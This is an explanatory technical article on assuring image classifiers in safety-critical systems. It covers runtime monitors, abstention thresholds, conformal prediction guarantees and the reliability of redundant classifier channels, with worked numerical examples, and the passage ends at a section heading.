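# Assurance architectures for image classifiers in safety-critical use

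## What an assured image classification system consists of

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories (tumour or no tumour, stop sign or speed limit). Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, often number in the millions and are set by training, an automatic process that fits them to labelled example images. In aircraft, cars and hospitals, a wrong classification can lead to injury. Designers therefore add components that catch some of the network's errors, and regulators ask for evidence that the whole arrangement, called an assurance architecture, works.

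### What the classifier outputs

For each image, the network computes one raw score per category. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. For example, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The system reports the category with the largest number and usually uses that number as the confidence score, which should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right.

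The arithmetic that produces the score does not guarantee that it is the true probability of a correct prediction. Calibration is the agreement between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Nine in ten of the predictions that a well-calibrated network makes at 90% confidence are correct. Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, note that poor calibration can leave a network overconfident or underconfident. Because the scores must add up to one, a network given a picture of something outside all its categories still divides the full amount among them.

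### Why high accuracy does not settle the matter

A classifier that is right on 98% of its test images is not necessarily safe. Safety depends heavily on how often the classifier is used. At ten images a second, a network with 99.9% accuracy makes an error every 100 seconds on average. Overall accuracy can also hide failures on rare categories. If 6 in every 1,000 people screened have cancer, a program that labeled everyone "healthy" would be 99.4% accurate.

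Errors also differ in severity. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that reads road signs. Mistaking a 30 limit for a 20 limit is much less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a 30 limit, yet both errors lower accuracy by the same amount.

An accuracy figure is an average over the test images, so it is weak evidence of performance under distribution shift, when the images met in use differ from those used for training and testing. Engineers try to limit this problem by specifying an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), list typical limits on altitude, lighting, rain or fog, geographical area and hours of operation (for example, only 10 am to 2 pm).

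Training data can fall outside a system's written operating limits. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked the 12,212 training images of a public runway dataset against a written operational design domain (ODD) for landing and found that only 7,868 of them, about 64%, fell inside it.

### Why ordinary software assurance fits badly

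Aviation has an established way of showing that software is fit to fly, which Goodloe of NASA describes in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. Engineers start from requirements and a hazard analysis, refine the requirements into a specification precise enough to test against, and refine that into code. At every step, they show which requirement each part supports. They then test the software against each requirement.

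Engineers also measure structural coverage (distinct from the "coverage" defined later) to find logic that the tests did not exercise. For the most critical software, the aviation guideline DO-178C requires a strict form called modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must produce every possible outcome of each decision in the code and of each condition within a decision, and must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. A component's design assurance level (DAL) determines how much of this work it needs. The levels run from A, where failure would be catastrophic, to E, where failure has no safety effect.

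A trained network lacks the specification that conventional assurance depends on. Goodloe asks what could specify a hummingbird other than many gigabytes of hummingbird pictures. Without a specification, a tester has no rule for determining the correct output for an unlabelled image. Structural coverage is also uninformative, because the code that runs a network is mostly loops of multiplication and addition, and a handful of images will exercise nearly all of it whether the weights are good or useless. Some researchers count activated neurons instead, but Goodloe finds that target easy to reach and not very meaningful.

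*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) also locates the break at the weights and the training process, which have taken over the role of source code but which no requirement specifies. The paper also objects that outputs vary from run to run. This applies to models that sample their output, such as language models, but mostly not to image classifiers, because a classifier with frozen weights normally returns the same scores for the same image. Its mistakes are therefore repeatable, but they don't trace back to anything a person wrote.

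How much of the old method still applies is debatable. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), also from DLR, calls requirement-driven certification unsuitable for AI-based systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took a milder position in its concept paper of March 2024, which kept requirements as the basis for assuring the system as a whole and added a new demand, "learning assurance", only for components that learn from data. Learning assurance means evidence that the data are correct and representative, and that the trained model performs adequately on previously unseen images.

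EASA's version seems the better description, because most of such a system is ordinary engineering. The concept paper divides a camera-based landing aid from the company Daedalean into 22 functions, of which the neural network performs two. Even so, the agency said it would initially accept no learned components at levels A or B. EASA (2026) released a successor to that paper for comment in June 2026. The underlying difficulty remains that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of systems that learn from data, as EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September.

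### One image, from camera to fallback

Designers can still try to build a safe system around a network that nobody can show is safe by itself. Sikar and colleagues hold that a safe classifier is necessary for a safe system but not sufficient. They are plainly right that it is not sufficient, since a failed camera or actuator can make a system unsafe even if its network is perfect. It is more doubtful that a safe classifier is necessary. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) argues nearly the opposite, that the network alone is unlikely ever to come close to perfection but that a network with a monitor beside it might be safe. Designers who add checks around a classifier are relying on this second view.

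Suppose an aircraft two nautical miles from touchdown has a camera in its nose and a classifier that labels each image "runway clear", "runway occupied" or "no runway". One image passes through the parts of the system described below, though few real systems have all of them.

The first input check uses satellite positioning and inertial sensors, rather than the image, to determine whether the aircraft is inside the ODD. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, with its wings within 10 degrees of level, among other limits. These are fixed rules, so engineers can verify them by conventional means.

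A second input check measures properties of the image itself. Dario and colleagues computed brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the quantity of edges, and rejected any image with a value in the extreme tails of the training data. This check is meant to catch the effects of fog, glare and failing sensors. Such images are often out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they differ from those drawn from the training distribution. They can occur well inside the ODD if the training set held few examples of some permitted condition.

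Next, the classifier scores the image. If it gives "runway clear" a score of 0.67 and the threshold is 0.90, the system abstains, which means it passes the image on without classifying it. The threshold sets the operating point, the balance between errors and abstentions. It is meant to stop images whose scores are spread over several categories, but it does not stop a wrong classification that has a high score.

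A staged classifier, or cascade, sends a doubtful image to a further network, perhaps a larger or more specialised one, which may be able to classify it. This can recover answers that the threshold would have discarded. A design with redundant channels instead has two networks classify every image in parallel, and a comparator suppresses the output when they disagree. One classifier for runway signs works this way. The second channel is meant to catch confident errors, and it helps only to the extent that the two networks make different errors.

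Another monitor, placed after the network, looks for signs that the network has made an error on the current image. The input checks are also runtime monitors, since the term covers any component that watches a classifier's inputs, internal values or outputs in use and can reject its output. Dario and colleagues recorded the ranges of values in the network's last layer before the output when it classified training images correctly, and rejected new images whose values fell outside those ranges. Guerin and colleagues used a simpler method in a simulated car, where a monitor compared successive frames and treated a pedestrian who appeared suddenly as a probable false detection.

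The system needs a fallback for images that any of its parts rejects. The fallback may be a person, a simpler system, or a safe action such as a go-around, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. In autonomous mammogram triage, radiologists read the examinations that the software does not clear. EASA warns in its September paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks for training, alerts and a workable means of override and recovery.

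### Wrong answers and missing answers

A wrong answer looks the same as a right one to whatever receives it, whereas a missing answer is visible because the guidance disappears from the display or a warning comes on. Whether a missing answer is harmless depends on the fallback. For a mammogram, it takes up some of a radiologist's time. On final approach, the pilots lose their guidance close to the ground, when their workload is high, and must either continue by eye or go around. Crews practise go-arounds, but the manoeuvre carries risks, and an aircraft low on fuel cannot keep repeating it. The landing aid in EASA's concept paper has separate functions for deciding whether to enable the output and for signalling when to abort the landing.

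Guerin and colleagues measured the effect for drones that must make an emergency landing in a city. A network labels the ground below as road, building, vegetation and so on, and proposes landing spots. A monitor re-examines each spot at full resolution and rejects any that contains a road or a building. If no spot remains, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The monitor caught about 80% of the bad spots, but it removed only about a third of the hazard (0.108 out of 0.320) when measured by where the drone would end up. Sometimes it had rejected the only good spot.

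### Counting errors and rejections

An evaluation of a monitor has to count the errors it catches, the errors it misses and the right answers it rejects, because leaving some of these out can make any monitor look good. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee* points out that a monitor that rejects every image makes the network safe but useless. For example, if a classifier gets 200 of 10,000 images wrong and the monitor rejects 1,500 images, including 120 of the errors, it misses 80 errors and loses 1,380 right answers.

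| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 8,420 | 80 | 8,500 |
| Rejected | 1,380 | 120 | 1,500 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

Coverage is the share of images the system answers, here 85%. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers, which is 80 out of 8,500, or 0.94%, compared with 2% for the classifier alone. The other three measures are shares of all 10,000 images. Safety gain is the share that are errors the system caught (120, or 0.012), residual hazard is the share that are errors it missed (80, or 0.008), and availability cost is the share that are right answers it rejected (1,380, or 0.138).

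Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the classifier's own error rate, while safety gain and availability cost add up to the rejection rate. Rejecting 1,500 images at random would catch about 30 errors and leave selective risk at 2%. The system in the example catches four times as many errors, but it also rejects between 11 and 12 correct classifications for each error it catches.

Guerin and colleagues introduced the last three measures in a more general form. They give every outcome a safety score and a mission score, then compare the monitored system, the unmonitored system, and a perfect classifier. An evaluator can then weight a missed stop sign more heavily than a misread speed limit, or count a needless rejection as a safety loss where a missing answer is dangerous. Dario and colleagues use simple proportions, which treat all errors alike. *Explaining Unreliable Perception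 in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same three measures to cars.

Measured figures can be much worse than the invented ones. The runway detector of Dario and colleagues was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images, under a strict standard for how closely its box had to fit the runway. With the ODD check, the image check and the internal monitor in series, safety gain was 0.097, residual hazard 0.105 and availability cost 0.311. The monitors caught nearly half the errors, but Dario and colleagues judged the loss of availability too great for deployment.

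The same results look worse when expressed as coverage and selective risk. Coverage is 59% and selective risk is 17.7%, so the monitors rejected about four in ten images, and the detector's results on the rest were only slightly more reliable than without monitoring. Random rejection at the same rate would have produced a safety gain of 0.082. The improvement is small partly because the ODD check rejects images outside the operating limits even when the detector handles them correctly.

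Evaluating a monitor image by image can also make it look better than it is. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations of a car with automatic braking and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars, most of them with smoke, glare, noise or some other fault added to the images. Measured by frame, the monitor did well, with a safety gain of 0.187 and an availability cost of 0.065. Measured by accidents, the results were more mixed. Without the monitor, 15% of the runs ended in a collision. The monitor prevented half of these collisions but cut availability by 80%. Part of that loss arose because any emergency stop ended the run, so a single false alarm removed all the remaining frames. A real car would drive on after a false alarm, although its passengers would still have gone through an emergency stop.

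### Kinds of evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For image classifiers, there are several kinds of evidence, which support different claims.

- Mathematical guarantees: how high can the error rate among answered images be, if the images in use resemble those used to set the threshold?
- Reliability theory: how often will the whole system fail, given how often its parts fail together, and how much testing would it take to show that?
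- Benchmark experiments: which scores, monitors and staged designs catch the most errors for the fewest lost answers?
- Formal verification: does a stated property hold for every input in a defined range, including inputs that nobody has tested?
- Certification exercises: what would a regulator accept, and at which DAL?
- Clinical trials and reader studies: do doctors find more disease, or do the same work with less effort, when they have the system?
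- Observation of systems in use: does the performance last once the patients, cameras and roads are no longer those of the study?

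## Mathematical guarantees for classifiers that may decline to answer

In the runway example, the system abstained whenever the highest confidence score fell below 0.90, but nothing justified that threshold. C. K. Chow derived the best possible rejection rule in the 1950s, while studying machines that read printed characters. The rule requires the true probability of each class, which no designer has. Newer methods instead use a sample of labelled images to bound the error rate. These bounds hold for any network, even a badly trained one, provided that the images encountered in use resemble the sample.

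### Chow's rule

Suppose that a correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of d, where d is between 0 and 1. For a given image, let p be the probability of the most likely class. The best answer is to name that class, which has an expected loss of 1 − p. Abstaining therefore has a lower expected loss exactly when 1 − p is greater than d, that is, when p is below 1 − d. A classifier that abstains in exactly these cases and otherwise names the most likely class minimizes the expected loss on every image, so no other rule can have a lower average loss.

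If the loss for abstaining, d, is 0.1 and the loss for an error is 1, the threshold for answering is a class probability of 0.90. For an image with class probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, answering has an expected loss of at least 0.33, so the system should abstain. The same reasoning covers errors of unequal severity. If calling an occupied runway clear has a loss of 20 and every other error has a loss of 1, the system should not answer "clear" when the chance of an occupied runway is above 0.5%, because the expected loss from that error alone exceeds the loss for abstaining (20 × 0.005 = 0.1).

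All of this depends on p being the true probability, and a softmax score may be far from it. An overconfident network might give a group of images scores of 0.95 but classify only 80% of them correctly. With d at 0.1, the system would answer them all, for an average loss of 0.20, whereas abstaining would give a loss of 0.10. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that the exact knowledge Chow's rule needs is impossible to have in practice.

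*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision to answer or decline depends only on which side of a threshold the true probability falls, so a designer doesn't need its exact value. With two classes and a rejection cost of 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, and a true probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as one of 0.96. But the designer still has to know which side of 0.8 the true probability is on, and cannot determine this from the network's own score.

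### A bound on the error rate among answered images

Chow's rule also needs a value for d. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, note that it would be hard to assign such a value to an autopilot disengaging. Their method, selection with guaranteed risk, lets the user set a target for selective risk instead.

1. Engineers collect labelled images that played no part in training, drawn independently from the same source as the images in use.
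2. They choose candidate thresholds for the confidence score. At each one, they count the images accepted (m) and the errors among them (k).
3. They compute an upper bound b on the true error rate at that threshold. It is the rate at which m images would produce k or fewer errors with only a small probability δ. Written out, b solves Σ C(m, j) bʲ(1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, where the sum runs from j = 0 to k.
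4. They divide δ by the number of thresholds tried and recompute the bounds.
5. They keep the threshold that accepts the most images while its bound stays below the target.

Suppose 5,000 images pass a threshold and the network misclassifies 10 of them, an observed error rate of 0.2%. With δ at 5%, the upper bound on the true error rate is about 0.34%. At that rate, 5,000 accepted images would produce 17 errors on average, and 10 or fewer only one time in twenty.

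The correction in step 4 is necessary because each extra threshold tried is another chance for one to look good by luck. If the engineers tried 20 thresholds, each bound must have a failure probability of at most 0.25% so that the chance of any of them failing stays within 5%. This raises the bound in the example to about 0.45%, more than twice the observed rate.

Geifman and El-Yaniv find their threshold by repeatedly halving the ranked list of images, which takes 13 tries for 5,000 images. Their proof sketch treats each threshold as fixed, although the search chooses later thresholds based on the errors at earlier ones. Engineers can avoid this by fixing the candidate thresholds beforehand. In the example, this raises the bound only slightly, from the 0.44% that 13 tries would give to 0.45% with 20 fixed candidates.

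Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on standard collections of photographs, with δ set to 0.1%. They used one random half of each validation set to choose the threshold and the other half to check it. The error rates below are based only on the network's first choice of class.

| Images and network | Target for selective risk | Coverage | Measured selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), VGG-16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
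| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), ResNet-50 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), ResNet-50 | 10% | 65.0% | 9.88% |

The measured risk stayed below the computed bound in all 38 reported settings. This confirms the arithmetic, but the data were split at random, which made the two halves alike, so the experiment could not show what happens when they differ. The networks are also old, and a more accurate one would classify more images at the same risk target.

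The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is useless, but a bad score forces the system to reject more images, which lowers coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal one that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. The CIFAR-10 network was right on 93.5% of images, so an ideal ranking would have met the 1% error target at about 94% coverage, whereas the real ranking reached 79%.

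Rabanser and Papernot trace such gaps to ambiguous images, limits of the network, poor ranking, small samples, and other causes, including distribution shift. They also find that the usual calibration methods do little to narrow the gaps. Those methods rescale the scores but rarely change their order, and the order alone decides which images a system accepts at a given coverage. Someone who sets the threshold by counting errors therefore gains almost nothing from better calibration, although it is valuable for applying Chow's rule directly.

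### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, provides a guarantee for a set of classes instead of a single answer. The most practical version is split conformal prediction. Engineers set aside labelled calibration images, say 999, and compute a nonconformity score for each, which measures how badly the network's output fits the true class. A common choice is 1 minus the softmax score of the true class. The engineers then sort the scores.

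For a 1% error target, the cut-off is the 990th smallest score, because (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990. The prediction set for a new image contains every class whose nonconformity score is no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.97, the set contains every class with a softmax score of at least 0.03, so if an image's three classes have softmax scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, its set contains all three.

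The proof ranks the new image's nonconformity score for its true class, which is still unknown, together with the 999 calibration scores. If the new image is no different in kind from the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions. The set omits the true class only if that score is among the ten highest, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000. The proof does not depend on the network, so a poor network produces large sets, but they are still valid. A 1% target requires at least 99 calibration images. With fewer, the only valid set is the one that contains every class.

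The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Images drawn independently from one fixed source meet this condition. Frames from three landings are not exchangeable with a frame from a fourth, because all the frames from one landing share the same runway, weather and light. For calibration, 999 frames from three landings are therefore closer to three independent samples than to 999.

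Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from sets that miss the true class to other kinds of loss, such as the fraction of a tumour that an outline leaves out. Let λ be a setting that makes the output more cautious as it rises, and let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration image i. The theorem requires that

- the n calibration images and the new image are exchangeable;
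- no loss exceeds some maximum B;
- a higher λ never increases the loss on any image (plus a technical continuity condition);
- the most cautious setting always meets the target α.

The procedure picks the smallest λ for which (L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) is at most α. The expected loss on the new image is then at most α. B, the maximum possible loss, stands in for the new image's unknown loss. With 999 calibration images, a maximum loss of 1 and a 1% target, the formula allows nine misses, which again gives the 990th smallest score.

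Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the procedure on outlining gut polyps in images. They calibrated it on 1,000 images, aiming to miss at most 10% of the polyp area on average, and tested it on 781 others. Over 1,000 random splits, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the expected loss is an average over possible calibration samples as well as possible new images. For split conformal prediction with 999 calibration images and a 1% target, the true miss rate after a single calibration will exceed about 1.6% one time in twenty. Selection with guaranteed risk instead limits the chance that the true risk exceeds the target to δ, which requires a more conservative threshold. A safety case concerns one system with one calibration, so the second kind of guarantee suits it better.

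### Turning a prediction set into a decision to abstain

A landing aid cannot act on a prediction set that contains both "runway clear" and "runway occupied". The natural rule is to answer when the set contains exactly one class and abstain when it contains several or none.

With 99% set coverage, more than 1% of a system's answers can still be wrong. Suppose that the system answers only when a set contains a single class, that 2,000 of 10,000 images produce such sets, and that 100 of the 10,000 sets omit the true class. These omissions tend to fall among the single-class sets, because a set of several classes has more chances to include the true one. If all 100 fall there, 5% of the answers are wrong. In general, selective risk, the error rate among answered images, can be as high as the error target divided by the fraction of images answered.

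Conformal risk control does not directly bound selective risk either, because selective risk does not always fall as the threshold rises. Excluding a wrong answer lowers the risk, but excluding a right one raises it. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their procedure can overshoot its target by an arbitrary amount when the loss can rise as well as fall.

Theory from 2025 and 2026 has largely extended conformal risk control to non-monotonic losses. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proved that the procedure still works for these losses if it is stable, meaning that removing one calibration image hardly changes the result. For a classifier that may abstain, selective risk (the error rate on the images it answers) exceeds the target α by at most 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × K / (n + 1), where n is the number of calibration images. K is the largest number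 of places that removing one image can move the threshold in the ranked list of scores, averaged over possible samples. With a 10% target, 1,000 calibration images and a K of 3, the excess is at most about half a percentage point. K is small when the confidence score ranks errors well.

Angelopoulos then calibrated an ImageNet classifier on 1,000 images, with a target of 90% accuracy on the images it answered. The estimated excess was 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was just under 90% without a correction and just over 90% with one. Learn then Test, an older high-probability method, was much more conservative and varied more from sample to sample. The proof still has a gap, because an engineer has to estimate the excess by resampling the calibration images, and nobody has yet shown that this estimate is always good enough.

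In *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Xu, Guo and Wei (2025) keep the prediction sets but calibrate them on accepted images alone. Selection can break exchangeability if engineers tune the acceptance threshold on the calibration images, because those images then influence the rule while the new image does not. Xu and colleagues therefore compute the threshold from the confidence scores of the calibration images and the new image together, which does not require the new image's label. The accepted images then remain exchangeable, and the guarantee applies to them. This exact version repeats the calculation for every new image, while a faster version computes the threshold once but provides only a high-probability guarantee. Limits that engineers fix in advance, such as those of an ODD check, preserve exchangeability if the same check also filters the calibration images.

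Xu and colleagues' guarantee still applies to sets of classes, so it limits wrong answers only if the accepted images mostly get sets containing one class. They also guarantee a minimum coverage, which a bound on selective risk alone does not. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) goes further and covers selective risk, the acceptance rate and overall usefulness in a single guarantee, even when engineers have chosen both thresholds using the calibration data. This is close to what an operator needs, because it is hard to plan around a landing aid with a proven error rate without knowing how often it will decline to answer.

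### Rare classes and changed conditions

All these guarantees are averages over images, so, like overall accuracy, they can mask failures on rare classes. If 1% of images show an occupied runway, a system can miss every one and still meet a 1% error target. A guarantee for each image would solve this problem, but *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can provide one for arbitrary continuous distributions.

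Engineers can get a partial guarantee by calibrating each class separately, which bounds the share of occupied runways whose prediction set omits "occupied". The bound remains valid if occupied runways become more or less common, as long as they look the same as before. A 1% target needs at least 99 calibration images of occupied runways, and if those make up 1% of the images, engineers must collect about 9,900 images to find them. The bound does not cover the share of "clear" answers that are wrong, which still depends on how common occupied runways are.

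Distribution shift is more serious because it breaks exchangeability, which every proof above depends on. A bound of 0.45% computed from clear-weather images is not guaranteed to hold in fog, and nothing in the system's output shows that the guarantee has lapsed. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) tightens any valid procedure of this type but still requires exchangeability. Later sections report experiments on how confidence scores behave under shift.

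One way to handle changed conditions is to weight the calibration images to match them. If fog appears in 2% of the calibration images and 20% of the images in use, each foggy calibration image counts ten times. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) uses such weights to extend its guarantees to shifted data. The designer must know the weights or estimate them well, and must assume that a given image would still have the same true class. The calibration set must also contain some foggy images, because weighting cannot replace missing ones. In this example, about 20 foggy images out of 999 would carry a fifth of the total weight, so the result would rest on a much smaller effective sample than 999.

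*Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) surveys several methods, including adaptive conformal inference, which Emmanuel Candès and Isaac Gibbs proposed in 2021 for data that drift over time. The system adjusts its error setting after every image. With a 1% target, it makes the setting 99 units more cautious when the prediction set omits the true class, and 1 unit less cautious when the set includes it. These steps balance only if about 1 set in 100 omits the true class, so the long-run miss rate approaches 1% however the data change.

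The method requires the true class soon after each answer. That may be realistic for a runway, which the crew sees a minute later, but a missed cancer can take years to discover. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) relaxes this requirement by using partial feedback. A guarantee on the long-run average also allows a burst of errors just after conditions change, when a safety system is most needed.

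A guarantee that still holds after the data distribution shifts may be of little use. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) makes this point about numerical predictions, whose error margins can grow too wide to inform a decision. Similarly, a classifier's prediction sets can grow to include nearly every class, so that the system abstains on nearly every image.

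### Railway signals and runways

The best-documented transport applications use object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find. Here, conformal methods usually widen the box by a margin so that it encloses the whole object with a stated probability. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, tested this on 3,414 images of French railway signals extracted from cab-view videos of 41 lines. They aimed for a 10% error rate. They left at least five seconds between detections to reduce the dependence between images.

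The first approach calibrated the margin on individual signals. One detector, YOLOv5m, did well after extra training on railway images. Its widened boxes enclosed 94% of the signals it had detected and were on average only 1.33 times their original size (measured as the square root of the area). But this detector produced few boxes, and these figures exclude the signals it missed entirely.

The second approach applied conformal risk control to whole images. Its loss was the share of signals not fully enclosed by a box, so overlooked signals now counted. The same detector had to enlarge its boxes by a factor of about 13 to meet the target. A stronger detector, DiffusionDet, needed a factor of about 3, or 1.6 when the loss was the share of signal area missed. Two detectors without the extra training could not meet the target however much they enlarged their boxes, because enlargement cannot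 help in an image with no predicted box. Another detector had a loss of 12% on the test images, above the 10% target. The theorem allows this because it bounds the average loss over many calibrations.

The first approach resembles reporting selective risk without coverage, since a detector looks better the less it reports. The second is the fairer test, and under it the guarantee required a large trade-off even at an error rate of one in ten. Andéol and colleagues think conformal prediction alone is unlikely to reach sufficiently low risk levels.

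Part of the trouble was that they had fixed the detector's confidence threshold in advance. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) calibrates that threshold first, then the box margins and the sets of class labels, and its guarantee accounts for all the steps. The method assumes that images are independent and come from a single distribution, which is slightly stronger than assuming exchangeability.

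In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) wanted the predicted box to contain the whole runway because the next stage of a landing system crops the image to that box and searches it for the runway's corners. With fewer than three corners, the system's estimate of the aircraft's position becomes unreliable. Two standard detectors scored 97% and 98% on the usual measure, which requires only that the box overlap the runway sufficiently. When the measure also required the box to contain the entire runway, the scores fell to about 1%.

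They then added conformal margins, aiming to fully enclose 70% of runways. The four versions they tested enclosed 73.9% to 77.1%, with margins averaging 7 to 12 pixels on each side. Scores on the stricter measure rose to between 53% and 57%. The versions probably exceeded the target because they split the permitted 30% error equally among the four sides of the box, which is a cautious way of combining them.

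Conformal margins made these detectors more useful to the next stage. But a 30% error rate is still far too high for landing guidance, and a stricter target would mean larger boxes and coarser crops. The error rate is also an average over single images, whereas a landing consists of hundreds of similar images. A 70% per-image guarantee would still hold if the detector failed on every frame in three out of ten landings.

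## Failure probabilities of layered classifiers and the amount of testing they need

The bounds in the previous section apply to a single classifier. The targets in those experiments ranged from 1% to 30%, far too high for landing guidance. An obvious remedy is to add a second classifier that may be right when the first is wrong. Reliability engineers have studied this idea since the 1980s, originally for duplicated software. Their theory explains why a second classifier usually helps much less than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest, and how many error-free tests are needed to support a claimed failure rate.

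### Two channels and the product rule

If two channels each fail on 1% of images and their failures are independent, both fail on 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, of images. Independence means that one channel's failure on an image makes the other neither more nor less likely to fail on it. Hardware engineers can often justify this assumption because parts in separate units wear out at different times. It is much less plausible for two networks classifying the same image, because a condition such as fog can cause both to fail.

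*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) analyses failures when some inputs are harder than others. It treats programs as random draws from all those that a population of programmers might write, and θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on input x. For image classifiers, the population can be all the networks that one training process might produce from different random starting weights, and θ(x) is then the difficulty of image x.

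Suppose a designer draws two networks independently. On any given image, both fail with probability θ(x)², so the product rule holds image by image. The overall rate is the average of θ² over the images met in use:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The product rule gives only the squared mean and omits the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every image is equally hard. Suppose 2% of images are hard, with a failure probability of 0.4, and the rest are easy, with a failure probability of 0.002.

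| Images | Share of all images | One channel fails | Both channels fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2% | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Easy | 98% | 0.002 | 0.000004 |
| All | 100% | 0.00996 | 0.0032 |

Each channel fails on about 1% of images, and both fail on about 0.32%, which is 32 times the 0.01% given by the product rule. Nearly all the joint failures are on hard images. If one channel fails, the image is probably hard, so the other channel's chance of failing rises from 1% to 32%.

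Adding channels reduces the chance of joint failure slowly. In this example, a designer would need six networks to bring the chance that all of them fail below 1 in 10,000, whereas two would be enough under the product rule. Eckhardt and Lee made a similar calculation for majority voting among programs that fail on 2 inputs in 10,000. Under the spread of difficulty they assumed, a failure rate below one in a billion required 17 programs, rather than the five needed if failures were independent. On inputs where more than half the population of programs fails, extra voters make a wrong majority more likely.

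Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, doubt that anyone could estimate θ for a new piece of software, since nobody writes the same program 50 times. Estimating θ is easier for neural networks, because a team can retrain one design 50 times and count how many copies misclassify each test image. But the theory gives an average over possible pairs, and a particular pair can be better or worse, so a safety case should also report the joint errors of the two networks installed.

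### Deliberately different channels

Retraining the same design produces only accidental differences. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to channels that designers build by different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if images that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It can also be negative, and then both channels fail together less often than the product rule predicts. Suppose channel B uses a thermal camera and also has 2% hard images, with the same failure probabilities as before. If none of its hard images are hard for A, both channels fail on only 0.0036% of images. If half of them are, both fail on 0.16%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on how much the hard images overlap, which a designer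 has to measure.

Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify a claim of negative covariance in a real application. They still recommend using different methods, because these generally reduce joint failures if the channels are equally reliable. If one channel is weaker, pairing it with the stronger one can produce more joint failures than pairing the stronger one with a copy of itself, even if the two channels are very different, because the weaker channel may fail too often on the images that are hard for the stronger one.

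### What a comparator can catch

A comparator like the one in the runway sign classifier catches every image on which exactly one channel is wrong. If both are wrong, it catches the error only when their wrong answers differ. For example, if a runway is occupied and one channel reports "runway clear" while the other reports "no runway", the comparator withholds the answer. If both report "runway clear", it passes that wrong answer to the crew. With only two classes, such as tumour and no tumour, two wrong answers are always the same, so a comparator misses every joint error.

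Compared with one channel alone, a two-class comparator using the pair of networks in the table has a safety gain of 0.0068, a residual hazard of 0.0032 and an availability cost of 0.0068. It rejects one right answer for each error it catches, whereas the monitor in the earlier example rejected 11 or 12. Selective risk falls from 1% to 0.32%, which is a worthwhile improvement, but a safety case that assumed independent errors would have claimed 0.01%.

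### The Knight–Leveson experiment

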